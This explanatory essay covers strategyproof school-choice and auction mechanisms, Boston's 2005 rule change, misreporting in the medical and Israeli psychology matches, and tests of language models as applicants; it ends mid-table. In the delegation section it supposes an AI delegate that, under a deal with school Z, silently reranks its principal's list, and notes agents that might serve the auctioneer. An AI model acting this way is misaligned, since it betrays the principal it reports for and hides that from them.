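# Strategyproof allocation when AI agents bid and match for people

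## Strategyproof matching, priorities and delegation: the terms and a worked example

In economics, a mechanism is a fixed rule that turns people's reports about what they want into an allocation, and sometimes into prices as well. An auction is a mechanism, and so is the procedure a city uses to assign children to its schools. Some mechanisms involve no money, because selling what they allocate would meet legal or ethical objections. *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize for Alvin Roth and Lloyd Shapley, gives public-school places and organs for transplant as examples.

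Without a price, the rule relies on preferences and priorities. Each applicant submits a preference list, which ranks the options. Each school has a priority order, the order in which it must consider applicants. Priorities come from law or policy, not from the school's own preferences among pupils. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *School Choice* (2003), mention the usual grounds: living in the school's attendance area, having a sibling there, or needing a bilingual programme. A lottery breaks ties. The same child may therefore be first at one school and last at another.

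A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Let f(P, R) be the place a student gets by submitting list P when everybody else's lists are R. Under a strategyproof mechanism, a student whose true list is P likes f(P, R) at least as much as f(Q, R), for every false list Q and every R. Because this holds for every R, a parent can submit an honest list without guessing what other parents will do.

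All of this assumes that people fill in their own lists, but often a delegate does it for them. The delegate may be an AI agent, a bidding program, an agency or a hospital. The principal is the person or organisation whose wishes should count. Strategyproofness is a property of the rule and does not cover what the delegate does.

### Three students and three schools

Roth devised the following example in 1982, and Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez use it with different labels. There are three students, a, b and c, and three schools, X, Y and Z, with one seat each.

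| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student a wants | Y | X | Z |
| Student b wants | X | Y | Z |
| Student c wants | X | Y | Z |
| Priority at X | a | c | b |
| Priority at Y | b | a | c |
| Priority at Z | b | a | c |

Nobody wants Z. Student a has the highest priority at X, which b wants, and b has the highest priority at Y, which a wants. Most of the results below follow from this mismatch between priorities and preferences.

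A student has justified envy when they prefer a place held by somebody with lower priority for it. A matching is stable if there is no justified envy, nobody prefers an empty place to their own, and nobody gets a place they would rather refuse. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962, reprinted 2013) introduced the idea for colleges that have preferences of their own. If an applicant prefers college A to their assigned college, and A prefers that applicant to someone it has admitted, the two can make a deal that upsets the assignment, which is why it is called unstable. School districts use priorities, so such deals are usually not a concern, and stability serves as a standard of fairness because no child loses a seat they wanted to a child with lower priority for it.

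### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley also gave a procedure that always finds a stable matching. Every student proposes to their first choice. Each school tentatively keeps its highest-priority proposer and rejects the others, who propose to their next choice. A school drops the student it is keeping if a higher-priority one proposes later, and matches become final only when the proposals stop.

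| Round | Proposals | What the schools do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a to Y; b and c to X | Y keeps a; X keeps c and rejects b |
| 2 | b to Y | Y keeps b and rejects a |
| 3 | a to X | X keeps a and rejects c |
| 4 | c to Y | Y keeps b and rejects c |
| 5 | c to Z | Z keeps c |

So a gets X, b gets Y and c gets Z. The students submit their lists once, and a computer does the proposing. In rounds 1 to 3, c's claim on X started a loop that ended with c losing X. The claim pushed b to Y, b pushed a out of Y and over to X, and a pushed c out of X.

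The resulting matching is stable. If a student prefers some school to the place they ended up with, they must have proposed to that school earlier and been turned away for someone with higher priority. A school only replaces its student with one of higher priority, so whoever has the place at the end also outranks the student who was turned away. Gale and Shapley also proved that every student does at least as well under this procedure as under any other stable matching, because it never turns a student away from a school they could have attended in some stable matching.

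It is harder to see why honesty is safe. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) probably gives the clearest explanation. With everyone else's lists held fixed, a student's menu is the set of schools the student could get by submitting one list or another. The student's own list cannot change the menu, so if the mechanism always assigns the school on it that the student ranks highest, lying cannot help. Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when it works this way for every student.

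Gonczarowski and colleagues found a direct way to compute a student's menu under deferred acceptance. They remove the student from the market and run the procedure with schools proposing to students. The menu is every school that ranks the missing student above whoever it ended up with, plus any school left empty. With b missing, all three schools propose first to a, who keeps Y. X and Z then propose to c, who keeps X, and Z stays empty. Student b outranks a at Y but doesn't outrank c at X, so b's menu is Y and Z. By the same method, a's menu is X and Z, and c's is Z alone. Each student gets the best school on their menu by submitting an honest list, and no list b could submit would get b into X.

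Many people don't see that honest reporting is safe in a strategyproof mechanism, and participants often misreport. Gonczarowski and colleagues therefore looked for better ways to explain these mechanisms. They also proved that no slight change to the usual description of deferred acceptance can make the safety of honest reporting plain in this way. Others look for rules that meet a stricter standard, obvious strategyproofness, which should make that safety easier to see.

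The guarantee covers only the side that proposes. Roth showed that no stable mechanism is strategyproof for both sides, a result that *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) restates in its survey of the theory. This matters little in school choice, because schools follow priorities and submit no preferences that they could misreport, but it matters more where employers or hospitals rank people.

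### Stability against efficiency

Under deferred acceptance, student a has X and wants Y, and b has Y and wants X. If they swapped, both would get their first choice and c would be no worse off. A matching is Pareto efficient when nobody can gain without somebody losing, so this one is not Pareto efficient.

The swap would give c justified envy, because it puts b in X, which c wants and where c has higher priority. Of the six ways to seat three students in three schools, only the original matching leaves nobody with justified envy. The one stable matching is therefore inefficient, so no mechanism can guarantee both stability and efficiency.

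The conflict doesn't always arise. If X had ranked b above c, the swapped assignment would also have been stable. Hoshino and colleagues cite an estimate of the conflict's effect in New York City, where students proposed under deferred acceptance. By that estimate, about 5% of the students could have had a school they ranked higher.

Onur Kesten proposed efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance to deal with claims like c's, which block another student for a while and then fail. It finds such a claim, removes that school from the claimant's list and runs the procedure again. Removing X from c's list gives a and b their first choices and leaves c at Z. However, the modified mechanism is no longer strictly strategyproof.

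### Top trading cycles and immediate acceptance

Where efficiency matters more, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez favour top trading cycles. They suggest treating a priority as an opportunity that its holder may trade, instead of a right to the seat ahead of everyone with lower priority. Each student points to their favourite remaining school, and each school points to its highest-priority remaining student. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, the students in it get the schools they point to and leave. In the example, a points to Y, Y to b, b to X and X to a, so a gets Y and b gets X, in effect trading their priorities. Student c then takes Z.

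Student c now has justified envy at X, because c outranked b there. Reporting honestly is still safe, because any school a student prefers to their final place was filled in earlier loops, which the student could not have broken by pointing elsewhere. *Efficiency, Justified Envy, and Incentives in Priority-Based Matching* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues, 2020) proves that with one seat per school, top trading cycles produces the least justified envy of any efficient and strategyproof mechanism. New Orleans adopted a version in 2012 and, according to *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice*, was the first school district to do so. Turkey's law, by contrast, rules out justified envy in university admissions, which points to deferred acceptance. The choice between the two mechanisms depends on what a priority is supposed to mean, which is not a mathematical question.

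Immediate acceptance, the old Boston rule, works like deferred acceptance, except that every admission is final. Schools fill their seats with students who ranked them first, in priority order, then with those who ranked them second, and so on. If students rank schools honestly, a gets Y in the first round and c gets X ahead of b. Student b's second choice, Y, is already full, so b ends up at Z even though b has the top priority at Y.

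If b ranks Y first instead, b beats a to Y in the first round, c still gets X, and a is left with Z. Student b has gained by lying, so the mechanism is not strategyproof. Now a also has a reason to lie: a has top priority at X and could have secured it by ranking it first. If a does that as well, a gets X, b gets Y and c gets Z, and no student can do better by changing only their own list. This is the same stable matching that deferred acceptance produces, but here two families had to submit false lists and the families had to do a lot of guessing about one another.

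| Mechanism | a gets | b gets | c gets | Justified envy | Efficient? | Strategyproof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | X (2nd choice) | Y (2nd) | Z (3rd) | none | no | yes |
| Top trading cycles | Y (1st) | X (1st) | Z (3rd) | c at X | yes | yes |
| Immediate acceptance, honest lists | Y (1st) | Z (3rd) | X (1st) | b at Y | yes | no |

Serial dictatorship puts all the students in one order, perhaps by lottery, and lets each in turn take their favourite among the schools with seats left. Students can't influence which schools remain when their turn comes, so they gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. But the single order overrides the schools' separate priorities and can create justified envy.

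When money is allowed, the standard strategyproof mechanism is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is 7, bidding 10 wins the item for 7, a gain of 3. Bidding 8 or 20 gives the same result, because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price, while bidding 6 loses the item and the gain. If the best rival bid is 12, an honest bidder loses and pays nothing, and winning would mean paying 12 for something worth 10. As in the menu argument, the other bids set the price, and an honest bidder buys whenever the item is worth that price. In a first-price auction, winners pay what they bid, so an honest bid never produces a gain and people bid below their value.

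### Putting a delegate in the chain

When a principal uses a delegate, the principal describes their wishes to the delegate, the delegate turns the description into a report, and the mechanism turns the reports into an allocation. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, calls this the delegation stack. Language models can already act as the delegate, at least in research. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, designed proxies that ask a person what goods are worth to them, keep a transcript and a running estimate of the person's preferences, and deal with the auctioneer. In online advertising the delegate is usually ordinary bidding software, and the platform that runs the auction often supplies it (Kolumbus and Nisan, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, 2021).

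Whether the delegate reports truthfully to the mechanism is a separate question from whether the principal should be truthful to the delegate. Strategyproofness addresses only the first. Under deferred acceptance, a delegate that pursues b's interests and knows b's wishes has no reason to submit anything except b's true list. Strategyproofness doesn't guarantee that b should describe those wishes honestly to the delegate, because that description never reaches the mechanism.

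Suppose the company behind student b's delegate has an arrangement with school Z, which is short of applicants, and the delegate moves Z up one place on every list. If b truthfully reports X, Y, Z, the delegate submits X, Z, Y. Under deferred acceptance, b then loses X to c, proposes to Z and ends up there. If b had falsely reported Y, X, Z, the delegate would have submitted Y, Z, X, and b would have got Y. So b does better by lying to the delegate, even though the mechanism is strategyproof. No report from b would make this delegate submit the true list. Student b can only gamble on X with Z as the fallback or settle for Y, which is much the same guess that immediate acceptance forces on families.

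Dube's main theorem covers cases like this. The most a principal can gain by misreporting to a delegate equals what Dube calls the delegate's within-range regret, the gap between the result of an honest description and the best result the principal could have steered the delegate to with any description. (Dube uses expected results because the principal doesn't know the other reports, while the example fixes those reports.) Honesty towards the delegate is optimal exactly when the gap is zero. A loyal delegate, one that takes the best action for the principal among those it can be steered to, has no gap. For b, the gap is between Z, the result of an honest description, and Y, the best reachable result.

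The identity is close to a restatement of the definitions, and Dube claims only that it generalises earlier results on auctions. It is useful because it shows that whether a family should be honest with its admissions software depends on what the software does with an honest description, as well as on the admissions rule. Zero regret doesn't mean a delegate is good, since a useless delegate that submits the same list whatever it is told also gives nobody a reason to lie to it.

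In the auction results that Dube builds on, users can gain by lying to their delegates even though the delegates try to serve them. Kolumbus and Nisan studied simple learning programs, not language models. Each program bids in a long run of auctions and shifts towards whatever bids would have done well so far. In one of their second-price examples, a user values the item at 0.4 and the rival at 0.5. If both report their true values to their programs, the first user always loses. If that user claims a value of 1, the program wins nearly every auction at an average price of about 0.27, for an average profit of roughly 0.13 per win. The price is low because the rival's program, once it keeps losing, earns zero from every losing bid, so nothing pushes its bids up to 0.5 and they stay scattered below that. With similar programs in a first-price auction, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users have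 no reason to lie, whereas people who bid for themselves do.

A companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), treats users' instructions to their agents as moves in a "meta-game" and finds that users can gain by misinforming their own agents in other settings too. Even a participant with a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, can gain this way, because the misinformed agent plays differently and the rivals' agents adapt to it.

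Dube presents the auction reversal as an instance of the same identity, though the fit is somewhat strained. The theorem treats each delegate as a fixed map from description to action and holds the other delegates fixed, whereas a learning program's bids depend on its rivals' bids. The identity therefore applies only if a whole run of learning counts as a single action. On that reading the learning programs are not loyal, because they look for good bids while taking their rivals' play as given, and ignore how their own bidding affects that play.

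It is unclear how far this carries over to matching. Dube calls matching and bargaining "the real test of its generality". In a one-off school match with fixed lists, rival delegates have nothing to adapt to, so the learning problem shouldn't arise, though it could return if delegates adjusted their advice based on each year's results. The loyalty problem does carry over. Dube observes that every deployment assumes, without certifying, that the delegate acts for its principal.

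### What can go wrong

The delegate may make a mistake. Suppose a's delegate wrongly concludes that a would dislike X and leaves it off the list. Student a then proposes to Y, loses it to b, and is matched to Z, while c gets X. This matching is stable with respect to the submitted lists, but under a's true preferences a has justified envy at X. Checking the match against the submitted lists won't reveal the envy.

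A delegate may also serve somebody else, as b's did. Outsiders can find this hard to tell from a mistake, since in either case they see only an odd list. Kolumbus and Nisan suggest that an advertising platform's bidding agent might optimise for the auctioneer, and they expect that other companies would then offer advertisers a better agent. This remedy assumes that advertisers can tell the difference between the agents.

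Strategyproofness guarantees that no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences while the other lists stay fixed. It does not cover a delegate that writes several of the lists. Such a delegate could, for instance, rank Z first for c, which would get a and b their first choices without making c worse off.

Finally, the priorities themselves may be wrong, and then good delegates don't help. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez cite two American court cases about decisions that officials made without software. In 2001 the Supreme Court of Mississippi found that a district could not refuse a transfer based on an unwritten policy. A year earlier a Wisconsin appeals court ruled for a pupil whom a district had turned away for lack of space after admitting three others despite the same shortage. In the example, suppose a clerk's error places a above b in the order at Y. Deferred acceptance then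 assigns a to Y, c to X and b to Z. Reporting truthfully is still b's best strategy, because the mechanism is strategyproof for any priorities, even wrong ones. But b has lost the seat at Y to a student whose correct priority is lower, and would have to see the school's priority order to find out.

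## How families and doctors report for themselves: Boston schools and the medical residency match

Until 2005, Boston assigned pupils to schools by immediate acceptance, which permanently fills seats with students who ranked a school first before considering those who ranked it second. Families filled in their own preference lists, as did the doctors and psychologists discussed later in this section. Their record is the baseline for judging an AI delegate, because the alternative is usually a person who also makes mistakes.

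### Gaming the old rule

A Boston family could rank up to five schools, and its best choice of list depended on what other families did. The school district acknowledged this in its 2004 guide, which advised parents who wanted a better chance at their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools".

The West Zone Parents Group, a volunteer association, had more detailed advice. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) quotes the minutes of an October 2003 meeting at which members heard of two strategies. One was to rank an undersubscribed school they liked first, and the other was to rank a popular school first and a less popular, "safe" one second. Following this advice took work, as the group's emails show. One parent planned to rank the Philbrick school second but worried that it had become so popular that only a first-place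 ranking would do. Another replied with a guess at how many younger siblings would take seats there and how many families meant to rank it first.

A safe second choice matters because some schools fill in the first round. A school is overdemanded if more students rank it first than it has seats. Immediate acceptance gives all of its seats to those students, so nobody who ranks it second can get in. A student who does so wastes that choice while other schools fill up with second-choice applicants. Ranking an overdemanded school second is a mistake whatever the family's true preferences, so researchers can spot it in the submitted lists without knowing them.

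Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues looked for this mistake in the 2001–02 applications for kindergarten, sixth grade and ninth grade. Few families made the mistake at two popular elementary schools that took pupils only from their own part of the city, but many did at popular schools open to the whole city.

| School | Seats | Students ranking it first | Students ranking it second |
|---|---|---|---|
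| Lyndon (own zone only) | 50 | 151 | 45 |
| Quincy (own zone only) | 112 | 187 | 35 |
| Hernandez (citywide) | 42 | 115 | 84 |
| Timilty (citywide) | 263 | 618 | 536 |

None of the 536 students who ranked the Timilty second had any chance of a place there. The economists' explanation is that citywide schools had no neighbourhood parents' group to pass the warning on. District staff had at first doubted that parents were strategic. The economists asked them which elementary school was the most popular, and they named the Lyndon. When asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, the staff said of course not, because you couldn't get into the Lyndon without priority.

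Of the 15,135 students in the study, 2,910 (19%) ranked overdemanded schools first and second. Of those, 782 (27%) got none of the schools on their list, compared with between 5% and 9% of all applicants, depending on the grade. Part of this gap would exist without the mistake, because anyone who aims at popular schools runs a higher risk. To measure the effect of the mistake, the economists reran the assignment with the second overdemanded school deleted from each list. Only 63 of the 782 would then have got a school they had ranked, and 46 of those were ninth-grade applicants.

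That is a small number to justify a reform, but it is a lower bound because it counts only one kind of mistake and one way of correcting it. Nearly two-fifths of the 782 would have got a school they had ranked by dropping their first choice instead, though some of those families may have known the odds and chosen to take the risk.

### The city's case for changing the rule

Boston Public Schools' *Recommendation to Implement A New BPS Assignment Algorithm* (2005), a staff presentation to the Boston School Committee, explained the problem with an invented pupil, Estella. She wants the Murphy school most, but it is popular and she has no priority there. Her second choice is the Channing, where she has a sibling, so her family ranks the Channing first. Under deferred acceptance, she could rank the Murphy first and, if rejected, still use her sibling priority at the Channing.

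The staff also described a real case in which a family ranked the Young Achievers school first and the Timilty second. The child had a middling lottery number and was assigned to the family's fifth choice. If the family had left Young Achievers off the list, the child would have got into the Timilty with the same lottery number.

The district had long reported that most pupils got their first choice. The economists' reruns showed that if families kept submitting the same lists, deferred acceptance would lower the share of elementary applicants who got their top school from 77.9% to 73.7%. The staff replied that the old figure counted stated first choices, and that many families had listed a school first because they thought they could get in.

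Superintendent Thomas Payzant based his case for a strategyproof rule on fairness. In a May 2005 memo to the committee, he argued that such a rule "levels the playing field" because it reduces the harm to families who strategise badly or not at all. At a public hearing in June, a father from the Dorchester neighbourhood said he took dozens of phone calls each year and had to tell callers not to rank his own children's school first. He said this advice enraged the parents he gave it to, while the existing rule hurt those who never heard it.

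A community task force had earlier preferred top trading cycles, which is also strategyproof. Payzant's staff objected that a sibling priority is meant for a particular child at a particular school and shouldn't be traded. They also feared that families would list schools they didn't want, hoping to have something to trade. In July 2005 the committee chose deferred acceptance.

### The levelling argument, premise by premise

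Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, turned Payzant's intuition into a theorem. Their model rests on four premises.

1. Some families are sincere and submit their true lists. The others are sophisticated and submit whichever list serves them best, given everyone else's.
2. Every school ranks all the students in a strict order, with no ties.
3. Sophisticated families know everybody's preferences and priorities, and know who is sincere.
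4. The lists settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no sophisticated family could do better by changing only its own list.

Under immediate acceptance, sophisticated students can put first whichever school they are aiming for, so their priority there counts in full. Sincere students put first only the school they like best, and at every other school they stand behind all the sophisticated students, whatever the official order. Pathak and Sönmez prove that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the stable matchings of a market with the priorities rewritten in this way.

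In the previous section's three-student example, suppose that only b is sincere. Students a and c then get their first choices, and b, who ranks the schools honestly, ends up at Z. If b becomes sophisticated too, b gets Y, a and c both do worse, and the outcome is the same as under deferred acceptance.

Two further theorems generalise the example. In the equilibrium that is best for them, sophisticated students do at least as well under immediate acceptance as under deferred acceptance. When a sincere student becomes sophisticated, that student ends up no worse off, and the students who were already sophisticated end up no better off. Pathak and Sönmez think this may be why the leader of the West Zone Parents Group spoke against the reform in 2005, asking the committee to keep the algorithm and help parents make informed choices instead.

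The clause about the best equilibrium matters little in practice. Pathak and Sönmez took the lists that Boston families submitted after the reform and randomly labelled between 20% and 80% of the pupils as sincere. On average, fewer than one pupil in a grade of about 3,000 would have been assigned to a different school in a different equilibrium.

The theorem shows that sophisticated families always have an advantage under the old rule, but not that every sincere family loses. A sincere student who ranks a school first moves ahead of a sincere student with higher priority who ranks it second, and so may prefer immediate acceptance.

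### The case for letting families gamble

Premises 2 and 3 don't describe Boston well. The city's priorities were coarse. Within a group such as "has a sibling at the school", a lottery decided the order, and families filled in their lists before anyone knew the lottery numbers. *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2009; journal version 2011) starts from the opposite extreme, where schools have no priorities and all families rank the schools in the same order but differ in how strongly they prefer one school to another.

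In their example three students compete for three schools with one seat each. The numbers show what each school is worth to each student.

| | Best school | Middle school | Worst school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under deferred acceptance, all three submit the same honest list, and a lottery gives each a one-in-three chance at every school, for an expected value of 1/3. Under immediate acceptance, student 3 does better by ranking the middle school first and getting it for certain, which is worth 0.4. Students 1 and 2 then each have an even chance at the best school, which they value at 0.8, so their expected value is also 0.4. All three gain because student 3 has shown, by submitting a false list, that they care less about the best school than the others do. Deferred acceptance uses only the order of each list, so it can't use that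 information.

The result holds for any number of students and schools, provided that families with the same preferences use the same strategy and the lists are in equilibrium. This is because a family could always pick its list at random, in proportion to how often the whole population uses each one. That would give it the same chance at each school as the lottery under deferred acceptance, so its equilibrium list must do at least as well.

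The effect on naive families is mixed. In a doubled version of the example, each type of student has one naive and one sophisticated member, and each school has two seats. The sophisticated student 3 avoids the best school, which raises the other five students' chances there from 1/3 to 2/5. The naive students 1 and 2 now expect 0.36, more than the 1/3 they get under deferred acceptance. The naive student 3, who should also have avoided the best school, expects 0.32, which is less than 1/3.

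The three economists also question how much can be concluded from the 19% figure, since a family may have had good reason to think its second choice would not be overdemanded that year. This is a fair point for a school like the Philbrick, whose popularity changed from year to year. It is harder to accept for the Timilty, which was overdemanded in every year the Boston data cover, and the district made past demand figures available to parents.

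Neither model fits a real city. In 2007–08, only 8 of Boston's 26 high-school options were overdemanded. About 22 would have been if families' tastes were unrelated, so families did want much the same schools. But in 2001–02, fewer than a third of pupils got their place without any priority. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) study large markets with coarse priorities and find that many sincere and many sophisticated students prefer immediate acceptance, while many others of both kinds prefer deferred acceptance.

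Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda argue that strategyproofness has a drawback, but they don't ask Boston to return to its old rule. Seattle did switch from a version of deferred acceptance to a version of that rule. At a hearing in 2004, one Boston parent had already complained of "a system that takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize".

### Misreporting when honesty is safe

The city's argument depends on families reporting honestly once it is safe to do so. The medical residency match is a strong test of this assumption, because the applicants are highly educated, the stakes are high and advice is plentiful. The National Resident Matching Program assigns graduating American medical students to residencies, the hospital posts in which they train. Since 1998 it has used a version of deferred acceptance in which the applicants propose. This version isn't formally strategyproof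 because it was adjusted for the medical market, but in simulations on five years of data, at most nine applicants a year, out of 20,000 or more, could have gained by misreporting. The program's website tells applicants to rank by true preference.

Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed students at 23 medical schools in 2012, between submitting their lists and learning the results, and asked whether their list was the exact order of their true preferences. Of the 561 students in the analysis, 83% said yes and 17% said no. About 5% said they had chosen their list strategically, and two people thought they had made a mistake. The remaining 11% gave other reasons, often a partner's job or a location. Many of these students may have reported honestly but not counted family among their "preferences", so Rees-Jones relies mainly on the 5% who said they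 had been strategic.

To check the answers, he also asked the students to predict their life at each of their top four programmes, including how happy and satisfied they would be. These predictions matched the submitted order less closely among students who admitted to a strategic list. Strategic lists were more common among students with weaker academic records. They were also somewhat more common among men and in competitive specialties, though the evidence for these two differences is weaker. The survey was voluntary, and people may not like to admit that they ignored official advice, so 5% is probably too low.

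A smaller survey points the same way. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, asked third-year students at one Midwestern medical school what would influence their lists. Of the 140 who answered, 63% said their own perceived competitiveness would matter at least moderately, although it should not matter at all. These students had not yet filled in a list, so their answers may show confusion that later advice would clear up.

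The evidence from Israel is better because the mistake is visible in applicants' lists. Since 2014, applicants for graduate study in psychology there have applied through a version of deferred acceptance that lets them rank the same programme twice, once with funding and once without. The funding is prestigious and unconditional, so hardly anyone should prefer to go without it.

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant had either ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out, and the two errors were about equally common. The count leaves out applicants whose only mistake was not daring to rank a favourite programme first, because the lists alone don't reveal it.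 They also surveyed applicants, and the answers understated the problem when compared with the lists.

### Which errors cost something

Deferred acceptance gives each student the school they rank highest on their menu, the set of schools that the other lists leave open to them. A mistake is therefore harmless unless it changes which school on the menu the student ranks highest. In the three-student example, b's menu is Y and Z. If b leaves X off the list, b still gets Y, because X was never available to b, but ranking Z above Y would lose b the place at Y. Similarly, a psychology applicant whom no programme would fund loses nothing by ranking the unfunded place first.

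In both studies, misreporters tended to be people whose mistakes were less likely to harm them. Rees-Jones found more strategic lists among weaker students. Hassidim and colleagues found that applicants whom no programme would accept on any terms were twice as likely to make the funding mistake, and that a smaller share of misreporters than of other applicants could have won funding. The harm is therefore smaller than the 19.5% figure implies, but not negligible, since some applicants did lose a funded place. Misreporting was still unwise, because applicants don't know which places they could get when they submit their lists. Someone who misreports because a funded place seems out of reach gains nothing if they are right and loses the funding if they are wrong.

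Short lists are probably the more serious error in school choice. Even under deferred acceptance, a student rejected by every listed school has no fallback. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that families who underestimate this risk rank too few schools, and that poorer families underestimate it more often. Boston's staff foresaw the problem in 2005 and planned to urge parents to list eight to ten elementary schools. The strategyproof rule doesn't protect unsophisticated families from this error, because they have ranked a few schools honestly and left out the rest.

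### What a competent delegate could repair

Under deferred acceptance, a delegate needs to know only what its principal wants, so it doesn't have to forecast demand or estimate how many other applicants have sibling priority. It could rank funded places above unfunded ones, ask about schools the family hasn't considered, and fill the list as far as any cap allows. Language models already seem suited to reporting preferences honestly, since Hoshino and colleagues found that they report truthfully more often than people do in comparable laboratory markets. Unlike a website, a delegate can also submit the right list without first convincing anyone that honesty is safe. It loses that advantage if the applicant tells it to aim low and it obeys.

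A delegate's job is much harder under immediate acceptance. With last year's figures, it could help any family avoid wasting its second choice, as the West Zone Parents Group did for its members. Pathak and Sönmez's theorem implies that each family that gains this help can only hurt those who already had it. If every family had a perfect delegate, nobody would be sincere in their sense, and the official priorities would count in full again. But delegates working from the same figures might all avoid the same school, leaving it half empty while supposedly safe schools nearby had too many applicants.

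Better lists would not raise the number of seats at the Lyndon above fifty. Under deferred acceptance, a delegate that knew student 3 cared less about the best school could not use that information, because the form has no place for how much a student cares about a school.

The hardest cases are when a mistake and an unusual wish produce the same list. Hassidim and colleagues found that applicants who reported a higher social and economic status were more likely to leave the funded place off their list. They think misunderstanding explains most such lists, but an applicant with money might also want to leave the funding to somebody who needs it. A delegate that silently corrected the list would help an applicant who had misunderstood but overrule one who meant it, so it would have to ask before making the change.

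## Language models as applicants in laboratory matching markets

Under deferred acceptance, a delegate that knows its principal's preferences only has to submit them truthfully. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested whether language models do this by having them play the applicants in small simulated markets. The prompts gave each model its preferences, so the experiments cover only how models turn known preferences into a submitted list.

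### Five applicants and five places

Hoshino and colleagues built markets with five applicants and five places. A separate copy of a model acted for each applicant. Its prompt gave the applicant's "true preference list" and told the model to get a place as high on that list as possible. The prompt also gave every other applicant's preferences and the priorities at every place, which economists call complete information. The researchers chose this as the hardest test because applicants who can see everything have the best chance of finding a lie that gets them a better place.

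The experiments used two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning switched off and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In five versions of the market, each applicant submitted one list and a mechanism determined the matches: deferred acceptance, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, immediate acceptance, random serial dictatorship or top trading cycles. Two other versions had no mechanism. Models played both sides and exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, and an applicant could formally apply at any point. In the "passive" version, a computer paired the two sides at random in each round. In the "active" version, the applicants chose whom to contact.

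Each version used three stories (job seekers and companies, students and high schools, parents and nurseries) and five sets of preferences and priorities. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and ran 100 markets for each combination with each model, 21,000 in all.

The mechanisms did better than negotiation. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of markets in every setting, while passive negotiation never exceeded 60%. Serial dictatorship gave an efficient result at least 99% of the time, while passive negotiation did so at most 46% of the time. Active negotiation usually produced stable matchings in fewer than 70% of markets, but it reached 99% or 100% in three settings.

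Five applicants can send only so many messages, so negotiation may get worse as markets grow. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* simulated customers looking for contractors and gave every customer an AI agent that could write to contractors. Requests rose fivefold, the share that got a reply fell from 48% to 2%, and the net benefit to the market fell by 88%. The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the cause is plausible, since agents can send messages more easily than contractors can answer them. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss. Schools and transplant programmes can't charge prices, but a central mechanism avoids the excess messages by taking a single list from each applicant.

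### Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance

Kesten's efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance is the least familiar of the five mechanisms, and it is almost, but not completely, safe for honest applicants. It first runs ordinary deferred acceptance and identifies interrupters, students whom a school tentatively accepted, causing it to reject someone else, and later rejected. It then deletes that school from the interrupter's list and runs deferred acceptance again. If there are several interrupters, it starts with the last one in the run, and it repeats the process until none remain.

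The deletion never changes the interrupter's own place, because that student was going to lose the school anyway. Some versions of the mechanism require students to consent to the deletion. Hoshino and colleagues used the version that doesn't require consent, so that applicants only had to submit a list, as in the other four mechanisms.

An applicant can still gain by lying, because the lie can turn someone else into an interrupter. For example, suppose there are three new students, d, e and f, and three schools with one seat each.

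| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student d wants | X | Y | Z |
| Student e wants | Z | X | Y |
| Student f wants | X | Y | Z |
| Priority at X | e | f | d |
| Priority at Z | d | e | f |

The priorities at Y don't matter here. If everyone is honest, d and f propose to X and e proposes to Z. School X keeps f and rejects d, who goes to Y. Nobody is an interrupter, so the result stands, and e and f get their first choices.

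Now suppose d falsely ranks Z second. After losing X to f, d proposes to Z and pushes out e. Student e goes to X and pushes out f, who ends up at Y. Student f is now an interrupter at X, because f kept d out and then lost the place. The mechanism deletes X from f's list and runs again. This time d gets X, e gets Z and f gets Y. The lie has moved d from second choice to first and left f worse off. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, the same lie would have left d at Z, d's true last choice.

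To find this lie, d must know what e and f want and how X and Z rank them. A student who sees only the final result can never be certain that a lie would have done better. Theorists call this property regret-free truth-telling. People seem to find the mechanism reassuring. In a laboratory experiment by Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 65% to 70% of subjects reported honestly under it, compared with 45% to 55% under ordinary deferred acceptance, where a student can never gain by lying.

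### How often the models reported honestly

Hoshino and colleagues counted a report as truthful only if it matched the true list exactly. The table lists their results alongside those from laboratory experiments with people.

| Mechanism | Strategyproof? | Truthful lists, people | Truthful lists, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | yes | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | no | about 70% | 87% |
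| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
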